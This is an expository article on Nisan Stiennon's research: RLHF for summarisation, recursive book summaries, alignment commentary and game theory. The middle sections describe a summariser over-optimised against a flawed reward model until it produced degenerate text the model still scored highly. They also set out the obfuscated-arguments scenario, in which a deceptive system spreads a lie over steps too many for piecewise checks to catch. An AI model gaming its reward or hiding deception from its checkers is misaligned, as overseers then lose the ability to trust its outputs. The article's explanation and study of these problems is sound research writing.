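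In a well-known accident during the project, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the model's text natural. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English.

### Learning to summarise, in three stages

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed most of the problems with the data. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labellers, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of two-way choices, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

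Stiennon is the first author, but according to the contribution note, the team randomised the order of Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler and Stiennon. The note describes the paper as a joint project of OpenAI's Reflection team, which Paul Christiano led.

The material was 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summary, or "TL;DR". The team first trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate these summaries. Then came three stages, which can be repeated:

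1. Labellers read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better one. The published dataset has 64,832 of these comparisons.
2. A reward model learns to predict the choices.
3. The summariser trains by reinforcement learning to get a high score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as.

In the second stage, the reward model gives each summary $y$ of a post $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. If people preferred $y_i$ to $y_{1-i}$, the loss is

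$$\text{loss}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_{1-i})\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability.

In one of the paper's examples, a labeller improved a summary about an old crush by changing "I don't like her" to "I still like her". The reward model scored the new version 0.64 higher, so it gave the edit a probability of $\sigma(0.64)\approx0.655$ of being an improvement, for a loss of $-\log 0.655\approx0.42$. In another, a friend had smashed the writer's phone after being shown a picture of a tarantula, and the labeller changed "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone". The score fell by 0.64, so the reward model gave the better summary a probability of only 0.345, for a loss of 1.06. In training, a mistake like this would push the scores almost twice as hard as the correct answer in the first example.

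In the third stage, the summariser $\pi$ maximises a penalised reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model trained by imitation and $\beta$ was 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty grows as a summary becomes more likely than it was under $\pi_0$. It keeps the summariser from always writing the same thing and from producing kinds of text that the reward model was not trained on. The average of the logarithm, known as the KL divergence, was 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the average penalty was 0.7.

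Ziegler and colleagues had already given the ideal solution for a reward of this form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.05$, a score difference of 0.64 multiplies the odds between two summaries by $e^{12.8}$, or about 360,000. One small error in the reward model would therefore make an ideal summariser strongly favour the "good friend" version of the tarantula story, though training in practice stops short of that ideal.

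### Results on Reddit and on news

People preferred the small feedback model's summaries to the original TL;DRs 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. The larger feedback model did better still, partly because its summaries were longer. After a correction for length, people preferred its summaries about 65% of the time.

However, the original TL;DRs were not a high standard. In a later paper by much of the same team, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) noted that the TL;DRs are often poor summaries. The feedback models in the 2020 experiment also benefited from thousands of hours of careful human work that the imitation models did not get. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said that a fair comparison would have cost too much.

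The team then tried the Reddit-trained models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
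| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model almost matched a model trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that it had learned something general about summaries, since about two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships. The human-written references look less impressive in the last row. The researchers found that many references either added facts that were not in the article or left out a key point because their writers assumed readers had seen the headline.

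### Optimising too hard

A reward model only approximates what people want, and Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a summariser against one. They trained a series of summarisers against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked people to compare the results with the original TL;DRs.

The summaries improved at first, but with more optimisation people liked them less, even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. At a KL divergence of 250, a plain request for help with learning gymnastics was summarised as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by swearing and a plea for help. Most of the samples in the paper follow the same template, whether the post is about a landlord, a roommate or a broken fridge,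 though the subject is usually still recognisable.

The team also optimised for ROUGE by generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest ROUGE score. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward models.

The final reward models also had flaws. Labellers edited some summaries to improve them. When an edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The same model scored a post's title above the title written twice in only 58.4% of cases. Such flaws do little harm when the model is only used to rank ordinary summaries, but a summariser trained against it may learn to exploit them.

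A later method does without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the ideal solution above and solves it for the reward. The difference in score between two summaries of the same post is then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_0\mid x)}$$

Putting this into the reward model's loss makes it possible to train the summariser directly on the comparisons. In late 2023 Nisan asked why Google had used RLHF for its Gemini models when DPO was simpler and apparently needed less computation. He wondered whether Google was too rigid to change methods partway through a project, whether DPO was worse in some way, or whether Google had used DPO and called it RLHF. This comment bears more directly on the OpenAI research than any of his others.

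### Books too long to check

Comparisons work only if people can judge the outputs. A labeller would have to read a whole novel to compare two summaries of it, which Wu and colleagues estimated would make each data point more than 50 times as expensive. So they split the task into pieces. Stiennon was a full-time contributor for most of the project, according to the contribution note, and Wu and Ouyang contributed equally as its leading authors.

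The method is recursive. A fixed procedure cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one, with its earlier summaries as context. The model then summarises a run of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. At each step a labeller can compare two outputs without reading the whole book, because the labeller checks them only against the text the model was given, which above the lowest level consists of summaries.

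Wu and colleagues tested their GPT-3-based models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the models could not have seen. Two people read each book, wrote summaries, and rated the models' summaries out of 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Its summaries were still much worse on average than the human readers' summaries, and often read like lists of events.

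The project also ran a test that was missing in 2020, of feedback against more examples. The same trained labellers now both wrote and compared summaries. For short passages, a model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples, even though a comparison took a third as long as writing an example. With half as much data, the two approaches were about equal. Feedback therefore helped more than extra examples, but only once the model had become reasonably good by imitation.

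Splitting the task can cause errors, because a model that sees only one passage can misread it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. Errors like this carry into the higher-level summaries, and whole-book summaries were rated lower than those from any single step. The summaries may also drop a clue in a mystery because it looks trivial until the last chapter. A model trained only on the first part of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, though training on the upper levels should have helped.

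Nisan later gave a toy example of a related difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose someone argues, for every cubic centimetre of Texas, that your missing earring is not in it, and concludes that the earring is not in Texas. If the earring is in Texas, the conclusion is false, but almost every premise is true, and anyone can check any of them. A layer one centimetre deep over Texas contains about $7\times10^{15}$ cubic centimetres, so even a million random checks would have about a one in seven billion chance of finding the false premise. This matters for any method in which people check a large task piece by piece, including the one for summarising books. The errors in the book summaries were unintentional misreadings, but a deceptive system could spread a lie across so many steps that no single step looked wrong.

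In another exchange, Nisan considered what it would mean to know everything a strong Go program knows. He thought no person could hold it all at once, and instead imagined a system that correctly answers any question about the program's understanding of a game, a move or a principle. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, replied that Christiano's work on "universality" aims at roughly this, but that a person would still need to know what to ask. Nisan also suggested trying to compress the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professional players.

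### Helpfulness, deployment and market forces

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had proposed obedience as a goal for AI systems. Nisan asked whether "intent alignment", where an AI tries to do what a person wants and not just what the person told it to do, would be a better goal. Ngo answered that he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction, which makes the two ideas similar. He preferred his own term because an AI that does what people want might act before anyone has asked it to. Nisan had worried about the opposite failure, an agent with so little initiative that it wouldn't ask a clarifying question. He decided that they agreed.

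*Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, a more recent post, describes instruction-following as AI developers' de facto main alignment target. Its author expects this to remain true until developers build the first AI with general, human-level abilities. The author thinks instruction-following is easier to achieve than giving an AI good values of its own, but has become less confident that it is easy.

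In November 2020, commenting on *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch 2020), Nisan asked for more discussion of the claim that alignment research is at best unhelpful for preventing extinction, because it speeds up AI deployment. He thought its benefits might outweigh this risk. Companies have an incentive to deploy AI with slipshod alignment, and it might then do dangerous things that nobody wants. Better alignment techniques could also lend legitimacy to governance efforts.

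RLHF is a natural test case for this argument because it makes models both more useful and better behaved. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended it "both from a capability and safety perspective". Stiennon and colleagues warned that the same techniques could be used to train a model to manipulate people, and could put many people out of work.

Nisan didn't think market forces would supply enough alignment just because customers don't want products that misbehave. He said he would believe this if alignment were so easy that any product that passed internal review and didn't immediately cause lawsuits was also safe enough not to end the world, but he didn't think it was that easy. He concluded that people would have to make a special effort, both to align one AI with one person and to align one AI with many people who want different things. The over-optimised summaries somewhat support the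 general worry, because the reward model rated them highly. But they were so plainly bad that no product review would have passed them, and Nisan was concerned about failures that a review would miss.

### Takeoff speeds

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as capable as people to being far more so. In his essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that takeoff would probably be gradual, with AI speeding up the world economy for years beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expected a more abrupt one, and described Christiano's view as the hypothesis that no secrets remain to be discovered by the time anyone builds advanced AI.

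Nisan objected in late 2021 that this was a caricature. Slow takeoff rules out only a single big secret that unlocks both 30% annual growth and the ability to enclose stars to capture their energy. It allows for many medium-sized secrets, each worth perhaps a billion dollars, that different companies discover and that together accelerate growth. The disagreement is then about how unevenly progress is distributed, not whether any surprises are left.

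Yudkowsky had also written that even if AI took four more years to arrive, everyone would still die. Nisan replied that the speed of takeoff and the risk of extinction are separate questions, because a slow takeoff could still end in disaster.

Nisan inferred that Yudkowsky had not read Christiano's essay until that September, and suggested that he might have other required reading to catch up on. Yudkowsky answered that he had read it when it came out and simply had not written down his reactions, and called the inference "weirdly uncharitable". Nisan retracted the comment and apologised, and Yudkowsky accepted.

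### AI companies and their commitments

In May 2021 Nisan posted "April 15, 2040", a two-minute piece that received 97 points, more than any of his other posts since 2014 except one on game theory. His later comments about AI companies are mostly about the exact wording of their promises.

In 2024 Nisan pointed out that OpenAI had changed its mission statement. In 2018 the mission was to "ensure" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By May 2023 it was to "build" AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI could fulfil the first version without building AGI itself, for example by helping someone else do it safely, but it could not fulfil the second that way. Nisan later added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone back to "ensure" on 5 May 2025.

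Either mission depends on what "AGI" means, and Nisan had found that experts disagree. A 2007 definition by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin requires a program to have its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified that the term means machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension", a definition that does not require feelings.

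On 4 February 2025 Google removed four commitments from its AI principles. It had promised not to use AI for technologies likely to cause overall harm, for weapons, for surveillance that violates international norms, or for purposes that violate international law and human rights. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies that share their values should support national security.

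Nisan did not take this as a sign that Google intended to violate human rights. He thought Google wanted to be free to build weapons that the US government could use to threaten such violations, since militaries exist partly to make threats. He expected the change to intensify the race to build AI and make a war involving AI more likely. Even without a war, he wrote, it would shift power from individuals to institutions that already have a lot of it, and in the meantime the AI systems might become autonomous actors with their own purposes.

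## Game theory of conflict, coalitions and mutual prediction, from 2020

*Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* (Nisan, April 2020) is about bargaining and, with 169 points, is Stiennon's highest-scoring post since 2014. It borrows two terms that LessWrong readers use for rival views of politics. According to LessWrong's *Conflict vs Mistake*, mistake theorists think society has problems because people are bad at achieving common goals, while conflict theorists blame opponents with incompatible goals. Nisan suggested that a person's choice between the two may depend less on worldview than on bargaining position.

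### Surplus and allocation

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. Nisan described each outcome of a two-player game by its surplus (how close it is to the frontier) and its allocation (how much it favours one player over the other). Moving towards the frontier fixes a mistake, since both players can gain, while moving along it is a conflict, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

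An example that is not in the post has both a mistake and a conflict. Two players currently get 2 each (2, 2), and could have (6, 3) or (3, 6) instead. Staying at (2, 2) is a mistake, because both alternatives are better for both players. But the players disagree about which alternative to choose, and once they are at (6, 3), moving to (3, 6) would lower the first player's payoff by 3.

Nisan described two bargaining strategies, which he called mistake theory and conflict theory. A player using mistake theory proposes to maximise the surplus first and discuss the allocation later. A player using conflict theory wants to agree on the allocation first and threatens to destroy surplus to get a better share. Mistake theory suits players who expect to be in a better bargaining position once the surplus has been maximised, and conflict theory suits those who expect to be in a worse one.

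Suppose the obvious reform in the example leads to (6, 3) and nobody can undo it. Before the reform, the second player can threaten to block it, which would lower the second player's payoff by 1 and the first player's by 4. After the reform, the second player has no threat to make. So the first player has a reason to complain about wasted opportunities, and the second has a reason to insist on fair shares, even if both understand the game perfectly.

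Nisan's own example was Proposition E, which San Francisco voters approved in March 2020 to limit new office space in proportion to new affordable housing. He thought supporters of affordable housing wanted to lock in a good allocation early. A commenter replied that fees from office construction were a major source of funding for affordable housing, so the measure would stop both kinds of construction. If the commenter was right, the measure was a mistake in the ordinary sense.

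### Objections to the bargaining post

*Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* opens with Nisan's warning that he didn't really know game theory. He drew the possible payoffs as a convex set, which means that any average of two possible outcomes is also possible. A commenter soon pointed out that this was a technical error because such averages aren't always possible. Nisan agreed, since the players may have no shared random signal. With a shared coin, the players in the example could choose (6, 3) on heads and (3, 6) on tails, for an average of (4.5, 4.5). Without one, they may have no way to compromise. Abram Demski replied that convexity is usually the more realistic assumption, because the environment is full of shared signals, such as the weather.

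The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether mistake theorists really expect to be in a stronger position later. If everyone became ten times richer, a poor cashier might have less leverage over a venture capitalist because people would see the cashier's complaints as envy, which fits the theory. But sexism might become harder to defend in a rich society, which would strengthen women's position. This seemed to Kokotajlo to count against the theory.

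In a review that follows the post *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games*, Demski objected to the word "first". In John Nash's bargaining game, players begin by naming threats, which determine what happens if talks fail, and then make demands. To choose a threat, a player must already have worked out what demands would follow. Players therefore think in the reverse of the order in which they act, so a rule that settles surplus first could make everyone concentrate on allocation. Demski preferred to say that mistake theorists consider surplus more important than allocation, and conflict theorists the reverse. On this definition, people will tend towards conflict theory when they think every available outcome is already close to the frontier.

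The review also noted that the post takes the outcome of failed talks as fixed. This is a more serious problem than the post's wording, because Nisan's claim is about how bargaining positions change on the way to the frontier. In the example above, the second player loses leverage only because the reform is irreversible, which the payoffs alone don't show. Nisan conceded in the comments that two players who have committed to the frontier have no basis for further negotiation, but he thought that real commitments are provisional and that both sides fall back on their best alternative if talks fail.

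He had written the post because he wanted a theory of what "superrational" agents should do in games where their interests partly conflict. Superrational agents take into account that others who reason as they do will reach the same conclusions. Nisan could not say exactly what such agents should know about each other. They needed accurate counterfactual beliefs about each other's actions, without knowing every logical consequence of what they knew. He had worked on this problem in 2018. The researcher Ghislain Fourny offered a solution concept for such games that always gives a unique, Pareto-optimal outcome. Nisan was interested and asked how it would handle random strategies.

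### Why play minimax?

In May 2020 Nisan turned to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that founded game theory. It begins with two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins whatever the other loses. Let $V(a,b)$ be the average amount player A wins when A uses strategy $a$ and B uses strategy $b$. The minimax theorem states that, if players can randomise,

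$$v^*=\max_a\min_b V(a,b)=\min_b\max_a V(a,b)$$

A can guarantee at least $v^*$, and B can keep A from getting more than $v^*$. In Matching Pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and A wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. Each player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing a side at random, so $v^*=0$.

The theorem does not show that a player should settle for the guarantee. Nisan was dissatisfied with the book's argument for doing so and gave another in *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*. He assumed that, whatever A does, A expects B to know how well B's chosen strategy will turn out, and to switch if B believes another would be better. The argument then has three steps:

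1. B knows that playing the minimax strategy would hold A to $v^*$.
2. If A were about to win more than $v^*$, B would know it and would switch. So A cannot expect more than $v^*$ from any strategy.
3. A's own minimax strategy guarantees $v^*$, so nothing else is better.

This assumes a lot about B, who must know the result of any strategy A picks, even an unusual one. The argument also fails when there are more than two players or when both players can gain, because players in those games aren't generally trying to minimise each other's payoffs.

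### Coalitions and stable sets

For games with more players, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked which coalitions could form and how their members might divide the proceeds. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, tried to work out what their answer meant. An imputation is a list of payoffs, one for each player, and $v(S)$ is the total that a coalition $S$ can guarantee itself. Imputation $x$ dominates $y$ if some coalition $S$ prefers it and can enforce it:

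$$x_i>y_i\ \text{ for every } i\in S,\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\le v(S)$$

A set of imputations is stable if no member dominates another and every imputation outside the set is dominated by at least one member.

Suppose three players divide 10 dollars by majority vote. Any two can take all the money, and one alone can guarantee nothing. One stable set is

$$\{(5,5,0),\ (5,0,5),\ (0,5,5)\}$$

Moving from one of these divisions to another benefits only one player, who cannot enforce the change alone. In any other division of the 10 dollars, at least two players get less than 5, and those two would prefer to take 5 each. The set therefore meets both conditions, although it doesn't determine which pair will form. Another stable set consists of every division that gives the third player exactly 1 dollar and splits the other 9 between the first two.

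A stable set can contain divisions that some coalition would like to leave. From (5, 5, 0), the first and third players both gain by moving to (6, 0, 4). But (0, 5, 5) dominates (6, 0, 4), so the second and third players could then move there, leaving the first with nothing. Nisan's interpretation explains why the first player might not make the initial move. He supposed that players share a set of "plausible" imputations with two properties. If a plausible imputation dominates another, the other is not plausible, because a coalition would move away from it. And if an imputation is not plausible, some plausible one must dominate it, because nobody would move to an implausible outcome. The sets with both properties are exactly the stable sets.

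Some games have no stable set. William Lucas found one with ten players in the 1960s, and Nisan compared it to hot potato. In the important part of the game, one of three players holds a bad payoff and can pass it to the next by forming a coalition with two others, whose payoffs rise each time.

Call the three regions $E_1$, $E_3$ and $E_5$, after the player who holds the potato. A point in $E_3$ dominates a point in $E_1$ if it gives the two helpers more. Points in $E_5$ dominate points in $E_3$, and points in $E_1$ dominate points in $E_5$, in the same way. Suppose a point in $E_1$ is plausible. Every point in $E_3$ that gives the helpers more is then implausible, so some still higher point in $E_5$ must be plausible. The higher points in $E_1$ are then implausible, so some still higher point in $E_3$ must be plausible, which contradicts the first step.

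Nisan considered several ways to describe what the players in Lucas's game believe. In one, they are unsure when the passing will stop, so they value each position at less than its face value. He wondered whether this was related to "farsighted" stable sets. John Harsanyi proposed a farsighted version in 1974 because the original stable set treats coalitions as short-sighted. In *The Farsighted Stable Set* (2015), Ray and Vohra objected that Harsanyi's definition still let a coalition dictate the payoffs of players outside it, and they modified the definition.

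Nisan's answer was to let players disagree about what is plausible. The first player might stop passing the potato because of a belief about what the next player believes, and so on. He gave axioms for such beliefs and sketched a proof that every zero-sum game has a set of beliefs satisfying them. But the axioms allow far too much, since in some games any single outcome can be the only one that a player considers plausible. Nisan attributed this to assuming so little about the players, who may even believe that others are badly mistaken. He thought that a theorist who knew the players' source code could narrow the possible outcomes considerably.

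### Agents that reason about each other's reasoning

In November 2021 Nisan posted *My take on higher-order game theory*, about agents that have accurate beliefs about each other. He credited the main ideas to another user, Diffractor, who had written a rough draft on the same framework, *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*.

Nisan illustrated the hierarchy with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A zeroth-order agent makes no prediction and swerves, because that has the better worst case. A first-order agent predicts the other driver's action and responds to it. A second-order agent knows that a first-order opponent will do this, so it goes straight and the opponent swerves. At higher orders, the game becomes a race to commit first.

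In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a third-order agent can be nastier by committing to cooperate with a probability equal to 51% of its opponent's. With the payoffs from the 2012 post (1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when only one player defects), a second-order opponent gets 0.02 by always cooperating and less by cooperating less often. It therefore always cooperates, and the third-order agent gets 1.49. This outcome is on the Pareto frontier, but nearly all the benefit goes to the third-order agent.

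To make this precise, let $A_0$ be the set of actions and $\Delta A_n$ the set of probability distributions over agents of order $n$. Then

$$A_{n+1}=[\Delta A_n\to\Delta A_n]$$

A first-order agent takes in beliefs about the opponent's action and returns probabilities for its own actions. A second-order agent takes in beliefs about which first-order agent it faces and chooses a first-order agent to act for it.

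When agents $a$ and $b$ of order $n+1$ meet, one looks for distributions $c$ and $d$ such that $c=a(d)$ and $d=b(c)$, so that each agent's beliefs match what the other does. One then draws a lower-order agent from each distribution, repeats the procedure until only actions remain, and calculates the payoffs. If more than one pair of distributions satisfies both equations, Nisan uses the pair worst for the player in question, which gives a lower bound on that player's payoff.

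Consistent beliefs may not exist if an agent's response is discontinuous. Suppose the player who wants to match in Matching Pennies always shows heads when indifferent. This player then shows heads if the opponent shows heads at least half the time, and tails otherwise. The opponent should always show tails in the first case and always show heads in the second. Both contradict the assumed frequency of heads, so no pair of beliefs is consistent.

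Nisan therefore required responses to be continuous, so that small changes in belief don't cause sudden jumps in response. He argued this is realistic because a program can query a probability to more and more decimal places without ever establishing that it is exactly one half. Such a program could keep checking forever, and tiny errors in its beliefs could then produce the equilibrium in which both players choose at random.

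The post summarises the hierarchy as follows. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

| Order | Beliefs about the opponent | Behaviour | Result between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Maximises its worst case | Each gets its best worst case |
| 1 | Its action | Best response | Nash equilibrium |
| 2 | How it responds to actions | Optimises, allowing for the response | Pareto optimum |

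The post does not establish the last result. The second-order agent it defines reaches only a Nash equilibrium against itself. Nisan promised to construct a better agent in a future post, but Nisan's next three full posts were on other topics.

### Infinite orders and sets of beliefs

Nisan expected the hierarchy to end at infinity, with agents that take as input beliefs about agents of their own kind. One commenter asked what would happen if a new hierarchy began with an agent that responds to an infinite-order opponent. Nisan replied that such an agent already belongs to the infinite order, so it is not really of a higher order. Without continuity, the hierarchy could continue through larger infinite orders, but agents of the same order would no longer be guaranteed an equilibrium.

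Another commenter suggested choosing the consistent distribution with the highest entropy, which is roughly the least committed one. That distribution exists and is unique, but it doesn't fit well with reasoning about what is possible. Suppose a process at heads moves to tails half the time and otherwise stays at heads, while a process at tails always stays there. The only stable distribution puts all its weight on tails, even though a process at heads may remain there for a step.

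The commenter proposed representing beliefs as convex sets of distributions instead. Nisan, who had already suspected that sets might be necessary, showed that a slightly weaker definition of consistency guarantees a least informative solution. An agent could then keep several consistent predictions without an arbitrary rule for choosing one. This solved part of the problem, but the post had also left open whether higher-order agents could find consistent beliefs by a continuous process. Nisan thought they might need a reflective oracle, the idealised device from his earlier posts.

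In February 2022 Nisan remarked that agents modelling each other may use different reflective oracles. This matters when a game has several equilibria. In Chicken, each driver's oracle could predict that the other driver will swerve. Each prediction is correct in one of the game's equilibria, but both drivers go straight and crash.

### The grain of truth problem

The same regress appears in a problem about learning that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players start out unsure of each other's strategies and learn from experience. Their predictions become accurate only if each player gives some initial probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. But what the others do depends on their own beliefs. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who is unsure which member of the class each opponent is using.

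Small classes were easy to find, but larger ones ran into impossibility results. One small class, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consists of the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until anyone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to uncertainty about these strategies is another strategy in the class.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem with the class of all strategies that a program can carry out using one shared reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. It also contains a best response to any opponents in the class, because the oracle can compare the values of two actions and break ties at random. One strategy in the class, $\zeta$, can represent uncertainty about the whole class. For every strategy $\pi$ in the class there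 is a constant $c>0$ such that $\zeta$ gives each sequence of actions at least $c$ times the probability that $\pi$ does. A player who uses $\zeta$ to predict opponents in the class therefore never rules out what they do.

When players with these beliefs repeat a known game forever, they eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. This holds even in Matching Pennies, where a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly equal value. An earlier impossibility result relied on this fact, because a small random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the impossibility result because their countable class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and because the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal.

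Players who don't know the game may avoid learning about it because exploring looks too dangerous. The paper uses Thompson sampling here, in which a player picks a possible environment at random according to current beliefs, acts optimally for it for some period, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is within any given margin of a best response then approaches 1. The strategies are limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approximate them ever more closely but cannot calculate how close it is.

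In *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth described the work as mostly a more complete version of an earlier paper by Jan Leike and others. The earlier paper dealt with unknown games, but Wyeth and colleagues say it did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

All these results assume that the players share an oracle, which Nisan had questioned. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The results also don't show that players will reach the Pareto frontier, since it is also a Nash equilibrium for both players to always defect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Nisan's 2020 question about which outcome on the frontier superrational agents should choose therefore remains open.

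### Research from 2021

The Center on Long-Term Risk supported the higher-order post with a grant to Stiennon and also gave him a summer research fellowship. The Future of Life Institute lists him in its class of 2022, with agent foundations as his subject, and says the research aims to understand how agents, both human and artificial, cooperate, compete and bargain.

Critch, his adviser, was working on related questions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which Critch wrote with others but without Stiennon, calls for studying games between agents that can read each other's source code, whether or not their designers are in equilibrium. It analyses simple agents that decide by proof, and conjectures that some of the results could be adapted to apply more easily to human institutions.

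Stiennon does not appear to have published a paper or thesis from this research between 2022 and 2026. The November 2021 post was labeled a work in progress, and its last section lists the technical work still needed to make the theory rigorous.
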